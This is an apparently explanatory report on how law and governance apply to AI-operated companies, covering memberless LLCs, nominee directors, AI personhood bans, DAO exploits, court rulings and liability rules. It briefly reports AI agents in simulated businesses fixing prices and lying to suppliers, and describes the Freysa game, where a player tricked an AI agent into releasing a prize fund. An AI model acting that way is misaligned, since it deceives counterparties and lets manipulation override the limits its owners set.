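A company gives the software a lawful identity. The software would need one to rent an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier, though a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin may not need one to collect the money. The software could instead pretend to be a human being, but that would be fraud, and anyone who asked to meet the person might discover the deception. Businesses are used to dealing with companies, and a company can send a different employee to each meeting.

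People might set up such companies for many reasons, including terrorism, charity and curiosity. One of the more plausible motives LoPucki suggests is avoiding blame. A founder could tell a program to maximize financial return and then give up control of it. If the program later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. In the simulated vending businesses, agents given much the same instruction fixed prices and lied to suppliers, so the worry is more than theoretical.

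LoPucki also worries that these companies could change jurisdictions. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else, and the law where it is registered usually determines who may control it and what it must disclose. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain and had been set up there to avoid Denmark's stricter rules. A company can also form a new company elsewhere, transfer its assets to it and dissolve. It can do all of this without moving its offices or equipment.

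Having copies in several jurisdictions makes a company even harder to ban. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning software-controlled companies. If a company had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But governments often imitate or coordinate with one another. If all ten acted together, the chance would be only 10 percent, so international agreement would make a ban much more likely to eliminate every copy.

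Bayern's main counter-argument is that software can already do nearly all of this with one willing human collaborator. An owner can tell a company's staff to follow a program's every decision, and criminals have long used shell companies. LoPucki replies that a human collaborator can go to prison, feel shame or refuse to go further. He is right that removing the last person removes these checks, but Bayern's point suggests that banning memberless companies would stop only a small part of the crime that software makes possible.

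The threat may be smaller than LoPucki suggests for other reasons too, at least for now. He concedes that governments can seize whatever property a company has within their borders. He also thought in 2018 that researchers might already have solved the problem of getting software to earn its own income, but all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' December 2026 trial lost money. At least one current model, Claude Fable 5, refused to commit insurance fraud even in a simulation, but a criminal could choose a model that would comply or modify one that is openly available.

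### Human directors who decide nothing

A legislature could try to prevent software from controlling companies by requiring every company to have a human director. Many legislatures already do, but they differ in how much they require the director to do.

| Type of company | Rule on human decision-makers | What software could still do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Directors must be natural persons, but the corporation may be able to do without a board | Control another company that manages the corporation | LoPucki |
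| Delaware LLC | Members can be companies | Make the decisions, if the operating agreement gives them to it | LoPucki; Bayern |
| UK company | At least one director must be a natural person | Control company directors that outvote the human one | LoPucki |
| UK limited liability partnership | Needs two members, but both can be companies, and it needs no board | Make the decisions, if the members' agreement adopts them | Bayern and colleagues |
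| German limited company (GmbH) | All directors must be natural persons | Give instructions to a director whom the owner can dismiss at any time | LoPucki; Bayern and colleagues |
| Swiss stock corporation or limited company | Human directors or managers have some duties that they cannot delegate | Run the daily business, with the human possibly liable for its decisions | Bayern and colleagues |

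LoPucki argued that a Delaware corporation can exist without human directors, because the statute lets its founding document replace the board with something else. Bayern had thought that Delaware's rule made this impossible. To test his argument, LoPucki registered BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provided that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the filing, but this is fairly weak evidence, because a court might still not uphold the certificate.

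The British rules may also have become stricter. Parliament passed a law in 2015 to ban companies from serving as directors, with possible exceptions, but the ban had not taken effect when Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017. It would not affect limited liability partnerships, which have no directors.

Where the law requires a human director, the post can go to a nominee, who agrees to hold it and follow another party's instructions. One contract that LoPucki cites has the director act "only under the express written instructions of beneficial shareholder" and resign within seven days of being asked. In one set of offshore records, the two nominees with the most directorships each held more than 4,000. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would have less than half an hour a year for each of those companies, enough time to sign documents but too little to manage the business.

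Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interest, and a nominee who blindly obeys the owner may well breach it. LoPucki reports that such obedience is still common, partly because owners can replace directors who refuse. In Delaware, a majority shareholder can generally dismiss the directors by written consent, without a meeting or warning. If that shareholder is a company controlled by software, the software can in effect dismiss the directors.

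Swiss law gives a nominee more reason to pay attention to what the company does. The directors of a stock corporation must supervise it themselves, and a court might treat handing everything to software as unlawful delegation. The director could then be liable for the software's decisions as if they were his own. But Bayern and colleagues note that the shareholder could promise to cover the director's losses. Swiss foundations, which never have members, face a further check, because the government supervises them permanently and expects at least three human trustees.

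A human-director rule is therefore useful even when the director is passive, because it gives courts and creditors a person to pursue. But it does not ensure that this person understands the business or could stop the software. A rule aimed at real control would have to specify what the director must be able to do, such as see the company's records, refuse a transaction and shut down the software without losing their job.

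### Laws against AI personhood

American states have meanwhile focused on whether AI can itself be a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills to deny AI personhood in 12 states since 2022 and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's 2022 law, passed before ChatGPT's release, also denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Tennessee's bill passed the state Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and the governor then signed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

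These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights to begin with. They mainly stop judges from recognizing AI as a person later. They don't obviously affect Bayern's two routes, because in both the LLC is the legal person and the software remains property. AI Frontiers points out that the four laws do not address whether a nonperson may run a corporation.

Some newer state bills would bar AI systems from management roles in companies. One in the Ohio Legislature covers "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" and would void any such appointment. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives contains a similar bar. Neither state was among the four with a law in force by September 2026. Delaware's draft bill on AI-managed companies would instead make an AI agent the lawful manager.

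Even the Ohio wording leaves gaps. Bayern's operating agreement does not appoint the program to any office, but a court might decide that it has a "similar role". A human nominee who follows the program's instructions would hold the office lawfully. A company registered in Delaware but trading in Ohio could also argue that Delaware law governs who may manage it. The bill would be most effective against an Ohio company that openly named an AI system as its chief executive.

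### The case against AI personhood, and the case for waiting

On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). If a court could treat an AI agent as the wrongdoer, the people who built it, profited from it or put it in charge might escape blame. The Pope also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Thaddeus Claggett, the legislator behind Ohio's bill, opposes AI personhood for a different religious reason, that only humans are made in the image of God.

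AI Frontiers opposes the bans but raises two further practical dangers. An AI system with the right to own property and control companies might accumulate wealth and power at people's expense. And because software is easy to copy, one developer could create a huge number of new "persons", which would be especially dangerous if they could vote.

The best argument for giving AI agents legal personhood is that it brings duties as well as rights. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, partly so that the law can hold them accountable. A court could then penalize an agent by taking away money or computing power it needs to pursue its goals. This would work only if agents respond to such penalties, which nobody has shown, and AI Frontiers itself argues that today's language models should probably not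 have legal personhood.

The Regulatory Review objects that the bans are premature and close the question permanently. A legislature can repeal its own laws, so the bans need not be permanent, but repeal could be slow if scientific opinion changed. For control of the economy, the Pope's concern seems more urgent than the debate about consciousness, because a company controlled by software can obscure human responsibility just as well when the software has no rights. A parent company is not always liable for its subsidiary either. An expert quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* said liability may depend on whether the owners kept up the corporate formalities and on what the parent expected its subsidiary to do.

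### Who has to name a human owner?

To find companies without human owners, officials would first need to know who owns each company. In 2018 LoPucki cited an estimate that a bill requiring American companies to report their beneficial owners had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress passed a similar law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021, but the Treasury has since removed most of its effect.

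In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. A final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 made the exemption permanent, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains. Only some companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they need not name owners who are US persons. FinCEN also said it would delete the information US persons had already provided.

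A Delaware LLC run by a program therefore doesn't have to tell FinCEN whether any human owns or controls it. Under the original system, its founder would have had to name someone, lie or leave a suspicious gap. The law firm Butler Snow, in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, cautions that the change is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for domestic companies. The Act is still law, so a later administration could try to restore the requirement, but it would have to collect the deleted information again.

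Reporting would not catch everyone, because a founder can name a nominee. The firms that register companies for clients also often fail to check identities properly. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 such firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents.

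In an earlier test, Sharman set up a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, so his name did not appear in its founding documents. The corporation then opened an account with one of the five largest American banks, which accepted a scan of his driver's license with an out-of-date address. The check was very weak, but a program with no human helper would have had no license to send.

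## What organisations governed by computer code have shown

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its rules and funds in programs on a blockchain, and its members usually change those rules by voting. DAOs are the closest thing so far to software-controlled companies, and together they hold billions of dollars. They have been less decentralized and less autonomous than the name suggests. A few large token holders can usually decide the votes, people have intervened when the code led to disaster, and American courts have focused on the investors behind the software rather than the software itself.

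### How a DAO works

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single company can alter it. Programs stored on it, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. Most decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) issue tokens that anyone can buy and that usually carry one vote each.

Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, describe the usual procedure. Suppose a DAO with $20 million wants to pay a programmer $50,000:

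1. A member with enough tokens submits a proposal, including the code that would make the payment.
2. After a short delay, the program records how many votes each member has. Tokens bought later do not count.
3. Members vote, or delegates vote for them.
4. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and enough tokens take part to reach a minimum, called the quorum.
5. The program sends the money, often after a further delay called a timelock. In some DAOs a trusted person has to start this last step.

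The timelock gives members a chance to notice a harmful proposal. But *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a delay helps only if someone has the power to cancel the payment. DAOs often give this power to a small committee, which can stop the program without a members' vote.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described DAOs as having automation at the centre and people at the edges. The automation is fairly simple: it counts votes and moves money, while people decide whether the programmer deserves $50,000. In an AI-operated firm, software would make that decision too, and might decide differently a week later. A typical DAO is therefore closer to a shareholders' meeting that can make its own payments than to an AI-operated firm. The zero-member LLC would go further, since it could follow a program that no voter could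 change.

### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

The first large DAO, named The DAO, raised about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, in the spring of 2016. The ether was then worth roughly $150 million. Investors were to vote on which projects to fund. Under the terms of the sale, the code prevailed over any description of it in ordinary language.

The code was flawed because it sent a member's withdrawal before reducing the member's balance. An attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the code had reduced the balance. If the attacker's balance was $100, The DAO would pay $100, and because the balance would still be $100 at the next request, it would pay $100 again.

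On June 17, 2016, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, or 30 percent of the total. Feichtinger and colleagues put its value at $50 million and note that The DAO was not yet operating. People had already discussed other possible attacks on it.

The attacker could not spend the ether immediately because The DAO's rules locked it in a separate account for several weeks. During that time, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the ledger's software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could claim refunds. On July 20, most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted the new version. Others objected that a ledger anyone could rewrite was not worth having, and they kept running the original as Ethereum Classic, which still exists.

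The program had followed its instructions exactly, and the DAO's members could not reverse the theft by voting. Developers and computer operators, mostly from outside the organization, did reverse it, which showed that the code's results stood only as long as the people running the ledger accepted them.

Such a rescue is hard to repeat. The DAO held roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence, so its failure threatened everyone who used Ethereum. The delay also gave people weeks to argue and write software. In most thefts since then, victims have had neither advantage.

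### A borrowed majority at Beanstalk

Beanstalk was a DAO that issued a digital coin meant to stay at one dollar. On April 17, 2022, an attacker took over its treasury with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the whole transaction cancels, so the lender needs no collateral. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reconstructs the attack:

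1. A day earlier, the attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. Beanstalk had an emergency function that could carry out a proposal after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it.
2. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion in various coins and deposited them in Beanstalk, which gave votes in return for deposits.
3. With more than 78 percent of the vote, the attacker approved the proposal and immediately triggered the emergency function.
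4. The program handed over the assets, and the attacker repaid the loan and kept the rest.

Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Part of the gap is probably due to the fall in the price of Beanstalk's coin to about 22 cents.

Giving votes to people with money at stake makes sense if they will suffer from bad decisions. The attacker held a majority stake for one transaction and had no reason to care what happened to Beanstalk afterwards. Recording how many votes each person held before voting began, as many DAOs do, would have blocked this attack. The 24-hour wait did not help because nobody recognized the proposal as a theft in time.

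People then took over from the code, though this time nobody rewrote the ledger. According to CertiK, Beanstalk's team shut off voting and paused the program. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that the team also offered the attacker a bounty for returning 90 percent of the stolen funds.

Attackers can also buy votes. In November 2023, one bought enough tokens in Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned DAO, to threaten its remaining funds, but members narrowly voted down the attacker's proposal. Six days later, another attacker bought more. The members' only remaining defence was a proposal to lock the funds permanently. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the attacker settled for about $10,000, and the DAO later gave control of the funds to a group of its former contributors.

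Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 incidents and found that most exploited people or economic incentives rather than faulty code. Security audits concentrate on the code, so an audit of Indexed Finance could have found every line correct and still missed that its votes cost less to buy than its treasury was worth.

### Who votes, and who could decide alone

Madhwal and colleagues collected data on 54 DAOs in October 2026. Members of these DAOs can let a delegate vote for them, so the distribution of delegated votes gives a good idea of who could control a decision.

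| Measure | Median |
|---|---|
| Share of delegated votes held by the largest delegate | 41.6% |
| Share held by the five largest | 88.7% |
| Share held by the ten largest | 97.8% |
| Number of delegates needed for more than half of delegated votes | 2 |
| Votes cast on recent proposals, as a share of all tokens | 4.3% |

In a DAO with 100 million tokens, a turnout of 4.3 percent would be 4.3 million votes, so just over 2.15 million tokens, about 2 percent of the total, would be enough to win. A quorum is supposed to prevent small groups from deciding for everyone, but in 24 of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could calculate this, the largest delegate could reach it alone. In another 11, the quorum was higher than the total votes members had delegated, so no proposal could pass unless members delegated more.

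These figures measure potential control. A delegate who can reach the quorum alone may still lose the vote, and a large delegate may represent thousands of members faithfully. But one person can control several delegate accounts, so the actual concentration could be higher. The sample also keeps only a small fraction of the 7,864 organizations in the original database, and only 25 of the 54 DAOs had finished a vote in the previous year.

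*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 48 DAOs with large treasuries. In 32 of the 36 that require tokens to be registered before a vote, less than half of the eligible tokens were registered. At Uniswap and Compound, two of the best-known DAOs, members had registered only about 19 percent of all tokens.

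Pahari and colleagues attribute part of the concentration of voting power to rules with sensible purposes. Registration can keep a DAO's own treasury from voting, and some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens to make them care about the long term. Each rule adds a step that small holders often skip. Delegation saves members the effort of studying every proposal, but it moves their votes to a few active people.

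Founders and other insiders sometimes have enough votes to decide alone. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which this was true of 7.54 percent on average, or about 66 DAOs. Because turnout is low, insiders in many other DAOs may need only a few allies to win a vote.

Someone with $200 in tokens can reasonably ignore most votes, as can a small shareholder in an ordinary company. But the company has directors to look after it between votes, while a DAO that leaves every decision to its members may have nobody in that role.

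### How courts found someone to sue

If a DAO is not registered as a company, an injured customer has to work out whom to sue. Courts gave broadly similar answers in three California cases.

A company called bZeroX ran a blockchain platform for betting on currency prices until August 2021, when it transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) later renamed Ooki. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, alleged that the founders expected the change to put the platform beyond regulators' reach. It sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading platform and failing to check customers' identities.

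In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), nobody appeared for the DAO, so a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the regulator's factual allegations and ruled against the DAO by default. The law applies to any "person", a term that includes associations, and the judge found that Ooki met both the state and federal definitions of an unincorporated association. The penalty was $643,542 and a permanent trading ban, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Claims Precedent Setting Legal Victory in Ooki DAO Litigation*.

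The order also covered web hosts and domain registrars, as The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* reports. A court cannot easily delete a program from a blockchain, but it can order identifiable companies to take down the website that most customers use to reach the program.

The judgment held no member personally liable, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. It also left unclear who counts as a member. The CFTC argued, in a passage quoted by Ifrah Law, that people join the association when they vote their tokens. Kramer Levin notes that the court did not clearly adopt this or any other test for liability. If voting did create liability, token holders would have another reason not to vote.

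In November 2021, someone tricked one of the bZx DAO's developers with a phishing message and stole about $55 million. Nineteen customers, who had lost $1.7 million between them, sued the founders and several investors for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (Goodwin, 2023). In March 2023, the judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of California allowed the main claim to proceed on the theory that token holders were partners in an ordinary general partnership.

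General partners have no limited liability. Each can owe all of the partnership's debts, so a customer who lost $90,000 could collect the full amount from one wealthy partner, who would then have to pursue the others for their shares. According to Quimbee's *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, the original company had moved about $80 million to the DAO and dissolved, so its founders may have given up the limited liability that a company provides. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* reports that the judge especially criticised a founder's comments about using the DAO to avoid regulation.

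The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the most detailed reasoning in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Lido pools customers' ether, earns rewards by helping to run Ethereum and keeps a share of those rewards. Andrew Samuels lost money on about 132 Lido tokens and sued, claiming that Lido should have registered them as securities. A company that appeared in Lido's defence argued that Lido was only autonomous software and could not be sued.

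The judge replied that Lido's alleged actions were those "of an entity run by people". Lido allegedly made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Lido could be a partnership even though its tokens were easy to buy and sell, because partners can agree to let others join and leave that way.

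The judge then considered which investors might be partners. Samuels's theory covered only those able to take a meaningful part in running the business. Three venture capital firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, had advised Lido, announced plans to help govern it or voted on its decisions, so the claims against them could continue. The judge dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens.

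None of these rulings followed a trial. The Ooki ruling was a default judgment, and in the other two cases the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the court refused to send the Lido case to private arbitration, because the defendants had waited too long to ask.

Donoho also describes *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, a February 2025 ruling in which a federal appeals court in New York found that a firm that had only developed an automated exchange was not, on the facts alleged, a seller of the tokens traded there. The case concerned securities law rather than partnership, so it does not contradict the Lido ruling. But it suggests that writing a program carries less legal risk than running a business with it.

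### Laws that let an algorithm manage

The obvious way to avoid unlimited liability is to register the DAO as a legal entity, as *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* notes on Eric Goldman's blog. Several legislatures have created special types of legal entity for this purpose. Pahari and colleagues list Wyoming, Vermont and the Cayman Islands, and JD Supra adds Utah.

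Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO register as an LLC and choose to be managed either by its members or by an algorithm, in the form of a smart contract. The law came five years before Delaware's draft bill on AI-managed companies, although Wyoming's lawmakers probably had vote-counting programs in mind rather than AI agents. It required that people be able to update the smart contract. A DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year would dissolve.

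Wyoming amended the law in 2022 to give management to the members, or to the members together with smart contracts. Tennessee passed its own law that year. The Tennessee law calls such a company a "decentralized organization" and lets it choose to be managed by its members or by a smart contract.

A second Wyoming law, in force since July 2024, created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. A DUNA needs at least 100 members, who are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It can run a business and pay people for their work, but it cannot pay its members dividends. Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt this form in 2025.

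These laws protect a DAO's members better than they protect the public. A registered DAO has a name, an address for lawsuits and assets that a court can seize, which is better for claimants than having to search for anonymous partners. But its members are no longer personally liable for its debts, and the laws do not require anyone to understand the code. The rule that people must be able to update the program is the most relevant to AI-operated firms, because it protects something people can actually do and not just a title they hold.

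### DAOs that use AI agents

Some developers want AI agents to take over some of the voters' work. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes moving to an AI-driven DAO in stages, partly in response to low turnout and concentrated votes. An agent could read every proposal, which few members do. But if many members used the same model, their votes could stop being independent.

Well-documented cases of a DAO giving an AI agent control of its funds are hard to find. The best-known attempt is ai16z, an investment DAO launched in late 2024 and renamed ElizaOS in January 2025. It was built around an agent modeled on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, but there is little public evidence of how much the agent decided by itself. Settling this would require knowing whether the agent could send money without a person's approval and whether anyone could cancel the payment.

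Someone trying to take money from an AI agent may not need to find a mistake in the code, as the DAO's attacker did, because a convincing message can be enough. This happened in a November 2024 game that did not involve a DAO. The game's developers put an AI agent named Freysa in charge of a prize fund and told it never to release the money. Players paid to send it messages. After 481 failed attempts, a player persuaded Freysa that the function for sending money was really for receiving it, and the agent paid out about $47,000.

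### Which lessons apply to AI-operated firms

An AI-operated firm would probably be easier to stop than The DAO was. Reversing the 2016 theft took the cooperation of people running computers all over the world. A firm with an ordinary bank account, a rented server and a commercial AI model depends on three companies, any of which could halt much of its business the same day. The firm would be harder to stop if it kept its money on a blockchain and ran an openly available model on its own computers.

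DAO members have a direct, legally simple way to change the code, but the voting figures show that most do not use it. The owner of an AI-operated firm might likewise have the right to replace the agent but never read its records, particularly while the firm is profitable. A single owner with a large stake has more reason to pay attention than a DAO member with $200 in tokens, so the problem may be worst in firms with many small investors.

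The technical failures are less informative. Beanstalk's program could not tell a theft from a legitimate proposal, but a competent AI agent might have noticed that the money was going to the proposal's author. Agents have other weaknesses, as Freysa's payout and the discounts at Anthropic's office shop suggest. An agent can also act between votes, whereas most DAO decisions take days.

The partnership rulings would also be hard to apply to businesses run by AI agents. The California judges could point to voters, investors and, in Lido's case, employees. If an AI agent ran a business for one person, there would be no second owner and so no partnership, though that person would normally be liable as the sole owner unless the business was held through a company. If the business were an LLC without members, claimants could sue the company, but there might be no person behind it.

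Outsiders would also know much less about an ordinary company run by AI agents than about a DAO. Researchers could count votes in 54 DAOs because the votes are recorded on public blockchains, and anyone could have read Beanstalk's fatal proposal a day before it took effect. Such a company's instructions to its AI agent and the agent's records are private unless a law or contract requires the company to disclose them.

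## Who pays when an AI-operated firm causes harm

Existing law usually makes a company liable for what its software does, so an injured customer can often win a case against an AI-operated firm. Collecting damages is harder, because the firm may own almost nothing and everyone behind it has a possible defense. The most promising remedies, such as compulsory insurance, ensure before an accident happens that there is enough money to pay claims. Proposals to penalize the AI agents themselves are more speculative.

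### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. It also linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out applications made after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference between what he paid and the reduced fare.

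In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including its chatbot, told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

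The ruling applied ordinary negligence law, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that relying on the wrong answer was reasonable and cost money. An AI-operated firm that blamed its agent would probably fare no better than Air Canada. But the decision does not bind other courts, the airline lost one defense only because it never produced the contract terms it relied on, and it could easily afford the $812.02 it was ordered to pay.

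### From the firm to the model's developer

Suppose an AI-operated firm sells electric heaters online. To save money, its agent switches to a new supplier without checking the safety certificates. A heater catches fire and does $600,000 of damage to a customer's house. The firm is a corporation with $50,000 in the bank, one shareholder and one human director. It rents its agents from an operator, which builds them on a large developer's model. The customer could try to sue the firm, its shareholder, its director, the operator and the developer.

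| Defendant | Main argument against it | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | It sold a dangerous product | It has only $50,000, or it has already closed |
| The owner | The owner underfunded the firm or treated its money as personal money | Limited liability protects most owners |
| The director | The director took part in the decision or ignored a known danger | The director knew nothing, and owes the duty to oversee to the company rather than its customers |
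| The operator | It let an agent choose suppliers without any check | The customer has to prove carelessness, often from the operator's private records |
| The developer | It released a defective or poorly tested model | American courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product, and the developer can blame the instructions |

The claim against the firm is the easiest to win. In most American states, a seller can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. But a victim who wins a $600,000 judgment against a firm with only $50,000 in assets can collect at most $50,000 from it. The owner may have taken out the profits as dividends, although creditors can sometimes recover money that an owner moved to avoid paying them.

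To reach the owner's personal money, the customer has to persuade a court to set aside limited liability, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Courts do this mainly in cases of fraud, or when owners mix a company's money with their own. It is often not enough that the company has too little money to pay. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable just because each company had little money, but it let the pedestrian try again with a different argument. An owner could split AI-operated businesses among companies in the same way.

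The operator and the developer are more likely to have money, but each can blame the other. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, would divide responsibility between them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a "developer" would include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product, so an operator that adapted a general model to run a shop might count as one. Stone explains in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that developers could face claims for defective design or failure to warn. A business that only deploys the system could be liable for misusing or modifying it, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. This condition helps victims because it makes them less likely to be left with only a defendant who cannot pay.

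### What a director has to oversee

Many companies must have a human director, but the law requires little of a director who leaves the business to others. Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main risks to them, and they must respond to serious warnings. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) best shows what the duty requires. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular discussion devoted to food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's case against the directors proceed because the board itself had made no effort to monitor the company's most important risk. Managers' work on food safety and the company's compliance with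 government rules did not satisfy the board's duty.

A director can therefore delegate the running of a business to an AI agent but must keep monitoring it. At the heater firm, the director would need regular reports on safety certificates and customer complaints. Some of these should come from a source other than the agent that buys the heaters, which may not recognize its own mistake. A second agent may also be a poor check. Anthropic found that the AI chief executive it appointed shared many of its AI shopkeeper's blind spots. The director would also need a practical way to stop sales after a warning.

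The duty is weak, however, because a claimant has to show bad faith. A director with a mediocre reporting system usually wins, but one who has no system and reads nothing runs a real risk of being held liable. A nominee with thousands of directorships probably runs the same risk, though only if someone brings a case.

If a director breaches a duty to the company, the injured customer is unlikely to be the one who can sue. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. A sole shareholder has little reason to sue a director who was following the shareholder's wishes. If the firm goes bankrupt, a trustee could bring the claim and share the proceeds among the creditors, including the customer. Delaware also lets an LLC's operating agreement remove most of its managers' duties, so a founder who expected trouble could avoid such a duty by choosing an LLC.

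### Firms with too little to lose

A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such a firm also has too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a firm has a 5 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $200,000 precaution would cut that chance to 1 percent. The expected harm would fall from $500,000 to $100,000, so the precaution would save $400,000 on average, twice its cost.

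A firm with $1 million in assets sees the decision differently, because it can never lose more than $1 million. Its expected loss falls only from 5% × $1 million = $50,000 to 1% × $1 million = $10,000. The precaution saves the firm $40,000 and costs $200,000, so a firm that cares only about profit skips it. In general, such a firm takes a precaution only if

cost of precaution < fall in the chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

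In this example, the firm needs more than about $5 million in assets before the precaution saves it money. A richer owner can keep each company below that threshold by splitting the business. One company with $10 million would save $400,000 by taking the precaution, but if the owner runs a similar business through ten companies with $1 million each, each has reason to skip it.

AI agents could make such splitting much cheaper, since each new company would not need its own managers. The firms could also be as small as the businesses in Andon Labs' December 2026 trial, which had $1,000 each. A firm that size would save $40 by taking the $200,000 precaution. The trial's businesses sold things like funeral programs, so the possible harm was small, but the arithmetic would be the same for any product.

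An AI agent that maximizes a bank balance would also lack the conscience or career worries that might lead a human manager to take the precaution anyway.

### Four ways to restore the incentive

Lawmakers could require firms to hold more capital or buy insurance, or could make the owner or the model's developer liable. All four options can work in the example, but each fails in different circumstances.

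| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital of $10 million | The precaution saves the firm $400,000, so it pays | Small but safe firms cannot afford to start |
| Compulsory insurance for $10 million | A fair premium falls from $500,000 to $100,000, so the precaution pays | The insurer has to be able to check the precaution |
| Owner liability | An owner with another $9 million faces the full loss | The owner may be poor, abroad or another company |
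| Developer liability | A large developer faces the full loss and has reason to require the precaution | The developer may not control it |

A minimum capital requirement is simple, but its effect depends on the amount. A $6 million requirement would make the precaution worthwhile but still leave victims of a $10 million accident $4 million short. The money also has to stay in the firm, because a rule that checks the balance only at registration lets the owner withdraw it the next day.

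Insurance is cheaper for the firm because it doesn't have to set aside the whole $10 million. If the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss, the firm pays $500,000 without the precaution or $300,000 with it, including the cost of the precaution. If the firm can't earn $300,000 from the activity, it closes, which is the right result because the activity would do more harm than good. But if the insurer can't tell whether a firm has taken the precaution, it has to charge every firm the same premium, and firms no longer have an incentive to take the precaution.

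Owner liability works well against a rich owner who lives nearby, but it would discourage the passive investment that limited liability exists to encourage. A narrower rule could make owners personally liable only when they put a firm into a dangerous business without adequate insurance. This seems a better fit for AI-operated firms, because it would hold the owner of ten thinly funded companies liable without exposing the owner of one insured shop.

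### What insurers will cover

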